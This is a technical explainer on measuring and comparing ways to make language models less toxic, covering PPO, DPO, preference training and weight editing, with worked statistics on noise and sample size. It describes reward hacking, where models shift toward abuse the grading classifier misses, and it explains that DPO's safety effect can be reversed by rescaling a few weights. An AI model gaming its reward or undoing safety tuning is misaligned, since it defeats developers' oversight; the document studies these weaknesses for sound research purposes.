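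Keeping toxic text would be the best choice if models trained on it were less toxic after treatment and stayed so after further training on an unrelated task. Otherwise it would be risky for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user can skip or undo the treatment and get the more toxic model underneath. Rewriting toxic passages takes the most work to prepare, so it would have to do better than replacing them with ordinary text. Deleting text with a mild filter would be the sensible choice if it did as well as either without harming minority dialects, since it takes little work and makes the model less toxic even before later treatment.

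## Reinforcement learning, and changes smaller than the noise

A developer can also train a model directly on toxicity scores. The model writes continuations, a classifier scores them, and training makes the low-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, usually done with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has made GPT-2 much less toxic in large experiments, but in small ones the change is often no larger than the difference between two tests of the same model. Learners who follow a popular course exercise often find that their model seems to have become more toxic.

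### How PPO lowers a toxicity score

Let π₀ be the original model and π the copy in training. For a prompt x, the copy writes a text y, and the classifier gives it a reward r(x, y), which is higher for less toxic text. Training tries to maximise the average, over many prompts and texts, of

r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its average is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the original's. Without the penalty, the model could get a high reward by answering every prompt with the same polite sentence. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has made a text 20 times as probable as before. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30, a large deduction from a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

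PPO compares each text's reward with the reward it expected for that prompt, which a second network estimates. The difference is the advantage, A. Texts with a positive advantage become more probable, and texts with a negative one become less so. To stop one batch from changing the model too much, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A )

where ρ is the text's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With δ = 0.2, PPO gains nothing by making a good text more than 1.2 times as probable in one round. The model then writes new texts, and the cycle starts again.

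### Why a clean model gives PPO little to learn from

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains TRL, a software library for this kind of training. The library's worked example, *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, uses a hate-speech classifier from Meta to supply the reward. Before training, the company tested four small models on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts. Their mean toxicity scores were 0.008 for BLOOM-560M, 0.016 for both GPT-2 and OPT-350M, and 0.020 for GPT-Neo-125M.

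Hugging Face chose GPT-Neo as its smallest model because it was the "most toxic", but it scored only 0.004 higher than the next model. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 10,000 texts per model.

All four models wrote so little toxic text that there would rarely have been any for PPO to penalize. The company therefore trained them only on prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3, to make toxic output more likely.

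Suppose a model writes a toxic text with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a clean text and 0 for a toxic one. If one logit decides between the two, the average reward changes with that logit at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.16 when 20 percent of texts are toxic, but only 0.001 when 0.1 percent are, so each round of training has 160 times less effect.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version. For any prompt, the size of the gradient (the direction and strength of the change that training makes) is at most

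6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the model's weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward among the model's own texts for that prompt. If all the texts earn nearly the same reward, σ is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the prompt. PPO has the same weakness.

This does little harm to a clean model, which has little to fix. But the bound also applies when the model nearly always responds to a prompt with abuse, because those texts all earn the same low reward. Razin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate didn't solve the problem, but a short phase of ordinary training on good answers helped. On some of their datasets, using 1 percent of the prompts for that phase gave 96 percent of the reward achieved with all of them.

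A newer algorithm, GRPO, handles small differences in reward differently. *Text Detoxification*, which trains a model to rewrite people's toxic messages, generates several rewrites of each message and rewards them for low toxicity and for keeping the meaning. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 therefore produce the same training signal as rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This keeps the signal strong, but if all the rewrites are already harmless, it may consist mostly of random variation in the classifier's scores.

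### A drop of 0.048, give or take 0.038

Hugging Face trained three models and tested them on toxic comments from another dataset. Each model added 30 tokens to a comment, and the company reported the mean and standard deviation of 400 scores. The last two columns are calculated from those figures:

| Model | Mean before (SD) | Mean after (SD) | Drop | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
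| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 (0.300) | 0.115 (0.251) | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.010 to 0.086 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 (0.318) | 0.092 (0.210) | 0.097 | 0.019 | 0.059 to 0.134 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 (0.303) | 0.151 (0.280) | 0.019 | 0.021 | −0.022 to 0.059 |

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that an endless supply of texts would give. For two independent sets of n scores with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their means is

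√( s₁²/n + s₂²/n )

For the smallest model, the standard error of the drop is √(0.300²/400 + 0.251²/400), or 0.020. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured drop. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 experiments.

The smallest model's drop is about 2.5 standard errors. If PPO had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one experiment in 70, so the improvement is probably real, but the true drop could be anywhere from slight to half of the original score. The evidence of an improvement is much stronger for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-J's drop is smaller than its standard error.

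Hugging Face says GPT-J improved only a little during training because the original model wasn't trained to produce toxic text. That doesn't fit the test results, where unmodified GPT-J scored slightly higher for toxicity than the small GPT-Neo, which improved more. The company also reports that large models were hard to train and that it froze some of their layers to save memory, which seems a likelier explanation.

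Chance could easily explain why PPO appeared to work better on the small GPT-Neo than on GPT-J. The drops in toxicity differ by 0.029, with a standard error of 0.028, even though only one of them clears the usual threshold for significance.

### The exercise that seems to make a model worse

The online course *Generative AI with Large Language Models* has an exercise in which learners detoxify FLAN-T5, a Google model used here to summarise everyday conversations about topics such as hats, flights and coffee breaks. Fernando (2023) published the code and full results in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*. PPO runs for ten rounds of 16 dialogues each and trains only 1.4 percent of the parameters.

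Many learners found that the toxicity score went up. Chris, in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, posted a rise from 0.027 to 0.044, which the exercise displayed as an improvement of "-63.55%". These are the results from people who gave both scores, including several from the forum thread *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*:

| Who reported it | Before | After | Change |
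|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | 0.027 | 0.044 | 64% worse |
| Another learner, replying to Chris | 0.018 | 0.029 | 56% worse |
| Fernando | 0.030 | 0.043 | 46% worse |
| *Toxicity mean value increased*, first post | 0.038 | 0.043 | 14% worse |
| Same thread, second learner | 0.031 | 0.036 | 13% worse |
| Same thread, third learner | 0.035 | 0.030 | 14% better |

Other learners reported only a percentage change. One in *Lab 3* got a result 56 percent worse. Another, in *Feedback on Lab 3*, got a 20 percent improvement but noted that the summaries weren't very toxic to begin with.

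Each of these scores is an average over only 11 texts. The code sets the number of samples to ten, but it counts from zero and stops only after the counter passes ten. Chris's progress bar also shows 11. With Chris's reported standard deviations, 0.036 and 0.060, the difference of 0.017 has a standard error of 0.021. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, widened slightly because the sample is small, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06.

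The "before" column also shows how much scores vary by chance. Everyone started from the same unmodified model, and the code takes the test dialogues in a fixed order, yet the scores range from 0.018 to 0.038. They differ only because the model generated different summaries, and the gap is larger than the rise that worried Chris. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing such tests, warns that two scores for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

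The learners' posts can't show whether the exercise makes the model worse on average, because people are more likely to post when a result surprises them. A member of the course staff told Chris that some learners got much better results when they reran the exercise. But anyone who keeps rerunning it will eventually see the score fall, whether or not PPO works.

The exercise also scores each dialogue together with its summary, so part of the score comes from text that training can't change. The model may also have learned very little from ten rounds of PPO, since the reward rose for eight of the 20 dialogues that Fernando examined individually and fell for the other twelve. Fernando's log shows a KL divergence of 29 from the original model in the first round, when the two models should still have been identical and the value close to zero. If the penalty was calculated from that figure, it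 could have outweighed the reward.

### Why percentages mislead near zero

A rise of 0.017 is 64 percent of 0.027 but only 3 percent of 0.5. The percentage therefore reflects how toxic the model's output was to begin with more than how much it changed.

The starting score is also uncertain. Chris's 0.027 has a standard error of 0.011, so the long-run average for similar dialogues could plausibly be from 0.003 to 0.05. Dividing by a number that could be close to zero makes the percentage very unstable.

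Percentages also exaggerate increases. A change from 0.027 to 0.044 is 63 percent worse, while the reverse is only 39 percent better. If training had no effect and chance produced both changes equally often, the scores would appear to worsen by about 12 percent on average. This bias may account for some of the alarming figures on the forum. Reporting both scores, their difference and a confidence interval avoids these problems.

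### How many texts a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate before an experiment how many texts it will need. They usually aim for 80 percent power, which means that if the true improvement is as large as expected, the 95 percent interval will exclude zero four times out of five.

For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four fifths of experiments land beyond it. If shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts are toxic and the two sets of texts are independent, the number needed from each model is

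n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a drop from 40 to 20 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80. In each row of the table, a method halves the number of toxic texts:

| Toxic share before | Toxic share after | Texts needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

When toxicity is rare, n is close to 47 divided by the original share of toxic texts, so the unmodified model has to produce about 47 toxic texts before an experiment can reliably detect a halving. The table also assumes a perfect classifier, and false positives raise the numbers.

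By the same reasoning, the course exercise could hardly have succeeded. With 11 texts and Chris's standard deviation, a drop would have to be at least 0.031 to have an 80 percent chance of detection, even if every score after training were identical. The unmodified model scored only 0.027, so even a method that reduced every score to zero would have produced too small a drop. With about 110 dialogues, learners could have detected a halving of the score.

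These calculations assume that the texts are independent. A typical RealToxicityPrompts test samples 25 continuations of each prompt, and continuations of the same prompt tend to be toxic or harmless together. If the correlation between two of them is 0.1, then 25,000 continuations of 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 7,400 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups understated the standard error on one reading test by a factor of three.

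### Paired prompts and bootstrapping

If both models continue the same prompts, researchers can compare them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are dangerous for any model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of that shared variation. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 ρ SE_A SE_B )

where ρ is now the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If ρ is zero, pairing makes no difference. The higher it is, the smaller the standard error.

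Suppose the unmodified model produces toxic text on 100 of 1,000 prompts and the detoxified model does so on 80 of the same prompts. If we treat the two sets of outputs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop of 2 percentage points runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. But suppose 65 prompts drew toxic text from both models, 35 only from the unmodified one and 15 only from the detoxified one. The 65 shared prompts contribute nothing to the difference, so comparing the models prompt by prompt narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 3.4 points, which is good evidence of an improvement.

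Comparing the two models' scores prompt by prompt might not make the GPT-J result statistically significant. The scores would need a correlation of almost 0.8 for a drop of 0.019 to be significant, and the correlation is probably lower with one random continuation per prompt. Hugging Face published only means and standard deviations, so outsiders can't check the correlation.

Sampling more continuations per prompt also makes smaller differences detectable, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. After that, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions reduces it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation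 between questions.

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval without a formula. From a set of 1,000 prompts, the program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every continuation from both models for each prompt it draws, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The program must draw whole prompts, because drawing single continuations would treat continuations of the same prompt as independent.

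Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an average such as expected maximum toxicity, because the ordinary formula works with one number per prompt. Bootstrapping is more useful for a ratio or a change in rank. It fails when a model produces no toxic text at all, because every repetition also gives zero. A simple rule for that case is that the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent outputs. A model with no toxic texts among 200 independent outputs could still have a true rate of 1.5 percent.

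### "No effect" and "not detectable"

GPT-J's interval runs from a drop of 0.059, about a third of its original score, to a rise of 0.022. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a method failed, and this experiment was too small to tell whether the score fell or rose.

To show that a method has practically no effect, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model as a check, as the learners on the forum did by accident. For scores as variable as Hugging Face's, an interval of plus or minus 0.01 would require about 7,000 texts from each model.

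Even a narrow interval describes only the models the researchers tested. Repeating PPO training with a different random seed gives a different model, and testing on more prompts doesn't measure how much such models vary. Researchers have to repeat the training to find out whether the method works in general.

### PPO at full scale

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, trained GPT-2 Large with PPO on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with Perspective as the reward. They compared it with their own method, Quark, which sorts the model's texts into five groups by reward and labels each group with a marker. The model learns to write text to match each marker, and at test time it always gets the marker for the best group. The test used the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as the DExperts study:

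| Method | Expected max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

Chance can't explain a fall from 0.520 to 0.044 on 10,000 prompts. But the first two rows' toxicity scores come from the 2021 study, while Lu and colleagues scored their own texts in 2022, so a change in Perspective may account for part of the fall. The perplexities aren't comparable either, because the table uses a new figure for the unmodified model, less than half the 25.45 in the 2021 study, but the old figure for DExperts. This makes DExperts look far less fluent.

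*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the same old figures for PPO, Quark and earlier methods next to an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for an unmodified GPT-2 Large. As a result, further training on non-toxic text appears to make the model more toxic, since the listed score after that training is 0.428.

PPO and Quark were scored in the same study, and their toxicity probabilities differ by 0.009 with a standard error of about 0.003, so the gap is probably real. Human raters favored neither model, judging each one's text less toxic than the other's in 12 percent of pairs. With enough prompts, a test can detect differences too small for readers to notice. The raters did favor Quark over unmodified GPT-2, judging Quark's text less toxic in 21 percent of pairs and GPT-2's in 7 percent.

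### Rewarding each sentence

PPO normally uses one reward for a whole text, which doesn't show which part was toxic. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward after every sentence, equal to the text's Perspective score before the sentence minus its score after. If the score starts at 0 for an empty text and is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55 after the first three sentences, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty.

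The sentence rewards add up to −0.55, the negative of the final score. The usual reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.55, which differs only by a constant. Both versions therefore reward the same thing, and the sentence version only gives the information earlier and more precisely.

Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large with four continuations per prompt and averaged the results of three runs:

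| Method | Average highest score of four | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards lowered the score by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for a single reward, and perplexity hardly rose. If the test had only 1,000 prompts and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap of 0.049 between the two versions would still be more than five standard errors, while the gap of 0.006 between DExperts and ordinary PPO would be less than one. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, but they required more calls to Perspective.

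Later work made the rewards even more detailed. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) has a language model criticise the text and turns its comments into additional rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's prediction. Its method, TOLE, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.206, compared with 0.237 for Quark and 0.288 for PPO in the same study.

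### Training against the classifier that grades

In most of these experiments, the same classifier both supplied the reward and scored the result. This overlap is a bigger problem with reinforcement learning than with filtered training data, because the model writes thousands of texts and shifts towards whatever the classifier scores well, including abuse that the classifier fails to detect.

Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores for Quark, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* and the work of Wu and colleagues, who reported no human ratings for their detoxification test. In the course exercise, the Meta classifier supplied both. It is also the default in Hugging Face's toxicity metric, according to the *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, and the TRL example names that metric as its test. The card gives the classifier's definition of hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics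 such as religion or ethnic origin. Yet in Fernando's notebook, the classifier gives a score of 0.74 to a sentence that only calls a film stupid. A model trained on this reward could therefore improve its toxicity score by learning to avoid harsh film reviews.

The toxicity scores reported on the forum rose even though they came from the same classifier that supplied PPO's reward. A mismatch between two classifiers therefore can't explain the rise, which leaves chance or a failure of the training itself.

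Li and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the overlap matters. They trained their own classifier on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions and used Perspective only for grading. PPO's toxicity probability was 0.130, against 0.044 in a study where Perspective also supplied the reward, and Quark's was 0.118 against 0.035, so both were about three times as high. The overlap may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies differed in other ways and Li and colleagues may have tuned PPO and Quark less well.

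Optimizing too strongly for the reward can also make the text less fluent and less varied. When Lu and colleagues trained Quark only on its highest-reward group, toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014 on their validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the variety of two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. TOLE adds random noise to its rewards so that the model can't learn exactly what the classifier scores highly, and in a test on sentiment this kept the text more varied. Its developers still expect models to find unintended shortcuts when the classifier is too simple.

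## Preference training and weight editing

PPO needs a classifier to score newly generated text throughout training, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of text pairs, each with one harmless and one toxic text. A newer group of methods uses examples of toxic text to find the directions in a model's activations that represent toxicity, then removes them without training the model. Most of these experiments use the same 1,199 challenge prompts, but their toxicity scores for the same unmodified model differ by up to 0.09, which is more than the lead some of the newest methods have over their competitors.

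### How DPO learns from pairs

For a prompt x, let y⁺ be the harmless continuation and y⁻ the toxic one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β ln[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm grows as training makes the harmless continuation more probable than it was in the original model. The second measures the same change for the toxic continuation. It has a minus sign in front, so the loss falls as that continuation becomes less probable. The constant β controls how far the model moves: the smaller it is, the more the probabilities have to change before the loss levels off.

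Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the usual value in these experiments, doubling the probability of the harmless continuation and cutting that of the toxic one to a tenth lowers the loss to 0.555. Lowering it to 0.31 requires the harmless continuation to become about 22,000 times more probable relative to the toxic one, but over 64 tokens that is only about 17 percent per token. Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, training can also lower it by making both continuations less probable, as long as the toxic one's probability falls by a larger factor.

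*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations used in much of the research on DPO and toxicity. The prompts are sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations, and PPLM, run in reverse, steered it towards abuse for the toxic ones. Nobody ranked the texts by hand, although PPLM relied on a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs.

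### What DPO changes inside the model

Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has a feed-forward block that adds up 4,096 fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

The vectors vᵢ are weights. The activation mᵢ depends on the text so far and determines how much vᵢ contributes. Each activation and its vector form a neuron, and some of the vectors make particular words more probable.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, in effect a single direction in the activations, to recognise toxic comments. They then found the 128 feed-forward vectors closest to that direction, many of which promote swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's final activations lowered the mean Perspective score on the challenge prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. DPO lowered it to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

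DPO barely changed the toxic vectors or any other part of the network, but the toxic vectors' activations fell. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activates these neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors without removing them. As a check, they rescaled a few weights in the trained model so that toxic neurons responded more strongly, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

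That check shows that the model can still write abuse, but it doesn't show that the rescaling reversed what DPO had done. The rescaling might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic as well, and Lee and colleagues don't report testing this. *Projecting Out the Malice* later found that amplifying toxic vectors quickly raised toxicity in a small Qwen3 model that had received no detoxification. The 2024 study also used the same probe to pick out the toxic vectors and to steer PPLM when it wrote the toxic texts, so a model trained to avoid those texts might be expected to use those vectors less.

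Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation on four models. Andrew Lee worked on this study too, so it partly corrects his own. The researchers took each unmodified model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, toxicity should have dropped nearly as far as with DPO itself. These are the mean scores from Detoxify, the open classifier:

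| Model | Unmodified | 256 toxic neurons changed | All neurons that moved away from toxicity changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16 percent in Mistral and about 3 percent in the other two models. (An appendix gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221, which would make its share 18 percent.) *Projecting Out the Malice* found something similar with a different method. Switching off the 500 most toxic vectors lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in the small Qwen3 model.

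Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of DPO's reduction in toxicity to small shifts across the whole network. Toxicity falls when the activation of a neuron whose vector points towards toxicity decreases, or when the activation of one whose vector points away increases. Sorting neurons by the direction of their vector and by whether their activation starts out positive or negative gives four groups. Changing all four groups together lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

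The researchers chose the four groups of neurons by the direction in which DPO had moved them. These groups contain 52 to 58 percent of all feed-forward neurons. The rest had moved towards toxicity, and changing only those raised GPT-2 Medium's score to 0.853. The shifts clearly matter, then, but it isn't surprising that changing only the neurons that moved away from toxicity can work better than changing them all. Sorting neurons this way also assumes that toxicity is a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2 Medium, about three quarters of the vectors pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another.

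DPO also raised perplexity more than it appears to in the results table, because the table gives the logarithm of perplexity. Llama's log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.69, so its perplexity doubled, from about 7 to about 15. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity rose by only 7 percent.

Both studies imply that DPO leaves the ability to write abuse in place. Anyone with the weights can therefore bring the abuse back, as Lee and colleagues did with a very small change. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suspect that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could expose them, but they didn't test this. Neither study measured whether further training on an unrelated task would undo the effect, or how easily a prompt alone could.

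### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

If the toxic directions survive DPO, a developer could try to delete them. Uppaal, He and colleagues do this with ProFS, which some later papers call DeTox, in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024). They run 500 of the toxic and harmless pairs through the model and subtract the harmless text's activations from the toxic text's at each layer, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer.

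These differences reflect more than toxicity, so ProFS first removes the part that lies along the average harmless activation, which mostly encodes punctuation and common words such as "the". Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. In GPT-2 Medium, the top two directions correspond to swear words, while the third and fourth correspond to topics such as politics, so ProFS uses only the top two. In larger models it uses ten.

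Let v₁ to v_k be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The edit is

P = Σᵢ vᵢ vᵢᵀ

W_new = (I − P) W

where W is the matrix that holds a layer's feed-forward vectors and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by P picks out the part that lies in the toxic subspace, and I − P keeps everything else. The developer edits the middle and upper layers once, and generation then takes no longer than before.

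Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). For a feed-forward vector w = (2, 1), the overlap with v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The toxic part is 2v = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from w leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no overlap with v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. But its first coordinate has dropped from 2 to 0.8. If that coordinate also helped the model predict ordinary words, the edit has damaged that ability.

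When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score fell to 0.099, compared with 0.268 for the full method. But perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9, and the text became nonsense.

ProFS works well even with mislabelled pairs, because swapping the two texts in a pair only reverses the sign of its difference vector, and SVD finds the same directions either way. Toxicity after the edit was almost the same even when half the labels were wrong. The drawback is that ProFS removes each direction regardless of sign, including whatever pushed the model away from toxic words.

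On GPT-2 Medium, ProFS lowered toxicity by 44 percent, from 0.480 to 0.268, using 500 pairs, while DPO lowered it by 24 percent, to about 0.363, using 2,000. This is good evidence that ProFS needs less data, but weaker evidence that it works better, because DPO had far fewer pairs than in the earlier studies. In those studies, DPO cut GPT-2 Medium's score by 54 percent (Lee and colleagues) and 61 percent (Yang and colleagues).

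### EigenShift and the subspace methods of 2026

*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) presents EigenShift, a method that edits the final layer, which turns activations into logits. EigenShift decomposes that layer's matrix into components and weakens those associated with toxic text. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the method reduced toxicity on Llama 2 by 58 percent and raised perplexity by 3.62.

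*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* changes a model's final activations during generation and leaves its weights unchanged. The paper has each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and marks a token as toxic if removing it sharply lowers the text's toxicity score. For each toxic token, it computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the final activations. SVD of these gradients gives a toxic subspace. The method then replaces the activations h with h − βPh, where P projects onto that subspace and β sets how much of the toxic part to remove. This adds about 3 percent to Mistral's generation time.

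The paper compares this final-layer projection with ProFS and EigenShift. Each cell gives the mean Detoxify score, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Unmodified | ProFS | EigenShift | Final-layer projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 (7.7) | 0.348 (8.9) | 0.346 (11.6) | 0.314 (9.2) |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.393 (9.0) | 0.287 (10.5) | 0.246 (13.2) | 0.259 (12.2) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.509 (13.4) | 0.423 (16.0) | 0.448 (25.5) | 0.362 (15.3) |
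| GPT-2 Medium | 0.543 (30.0) | 0.245 (33.5) | 0.549 (30.0) | 0.539 (30.2) |

EigenShift degrades the larger models the most. It nearly doubles GPT-J's perplexity and lowers average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tests by 1.4 to 3.3 points. ProFS and the final-layer projection change that average by less than one point. On Mistral-7B, applying the projection only when a classifier predicts a toxic token works even better, with a toxicity score of 0.286 and a perplexity of 8.6.

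The final-layer projection has almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, which the paper attributes to the small model's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is that the method uses 1,024 directions for every model, and GPT-2 Medium's activations have 1,024 dimensions. If the directions span the whole space, the projection P is the identity and the method only multiplies the activations by 1 − β. Every logit then shrinks by the same factor, so the most likely token doesn't change. The number 1,024 comes from EigenShift, which may have failed on GPT-2 Medium for the same reason.

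*Projecting Out the Malice* removes far fewer directions, between 5 and 14 depending on the model. Its method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers in the same way as ProFS, then keeps those that promote the most words on a list of swear words and slurs. It combines them into one subspace and removes that subspace from the feed-forward weights across a range of layers. In a control test on Qwen3-8B, removing the same number of random directions left toxicity near its original level (0.462, compared with 0.452) and raised perplexity more than GLOSS did, so the choice of directions matters.

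| Model | Unmodified | DPO, 2,000 pairs | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 (13.2) | 0.367 (14.0) | 0.374 (14.5) | 0.283 (14.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.7) | 0.275 (10.7) | 0.296 (11.6) | 0.245 (11.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 (15.8) | 0.291 (15.2) | 0.231 (18.8) | 0.228 (17.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 (11.9) | 0.368 (12.9) | 0.277 (14.7) | 0.262 (14.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.6) | 0.392 (11.3) | 0.317 (12.5) | 0.253 (11.4) |
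| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 (9.7) | 0.292 (9.9) | 0.227 (10.8) | 0.214 (10.1) |

GLOSS has the lowest toxicity of the four on every model, with lower perplexity than ProFS. But a much simpler method, in which the model checks its own output and retries or refuses if the text seems harmful, does about as well on Qwen3-8B (0.243) and Llama (0.248).

Selecting directions by a word list also targets open swearing more than veiled abuse. In GPT-J and Llama, one of the top directions that GLOSS removes promotes "male" and "female" along with sexual terms, so the edit may affect harmless text about men and women. The GLOSS paper didn't test this. It measured capability through perplexity, repetition and similarity to Wikipedia, so its results can't be compared with the seven-test averages for the other methods.

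### One greedy continuation per prompt

These studies generally generate one short continuation for each challenge prompt and report the mean toxicity score. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* mentions only "identical decoding settings" for all models.

Greedy decoding gives the same text for a given prompt every time, so it removes the sampling noise that affected the PPO exercises, but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With 1,199 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, the 95 percent margin of error on a difference between two methods can be as large as 0.04. A paired comparison would usually narrow this margin.

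A greedy test also measures only the model's most probable word at each step. Suppose an abusive word has a probability of 0.51 and a harmless one 0.49. A method that swaps these probabilities turns a toxic continuation into a clean one in the test, but a chatbot that samples its words would be almost as abusive as before. Another method might cut the abusive word's probability from 0.95 to 0.55. The chatbot would then produce that word much less often, but the greedy test would show no change.

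Many challenge prompts stop just before a likely swear word, so such reversals could be common. Lee and colleagues list the five most likely next tokens for three prompts of this kind. After DPO, a harmless word ranks first each time, but the original swear word is still in the top five. They also found that the swear word's average probability over 295 prompts fell sharply, so DPO did more than change the order, though greedy scores alone can't show how much more.

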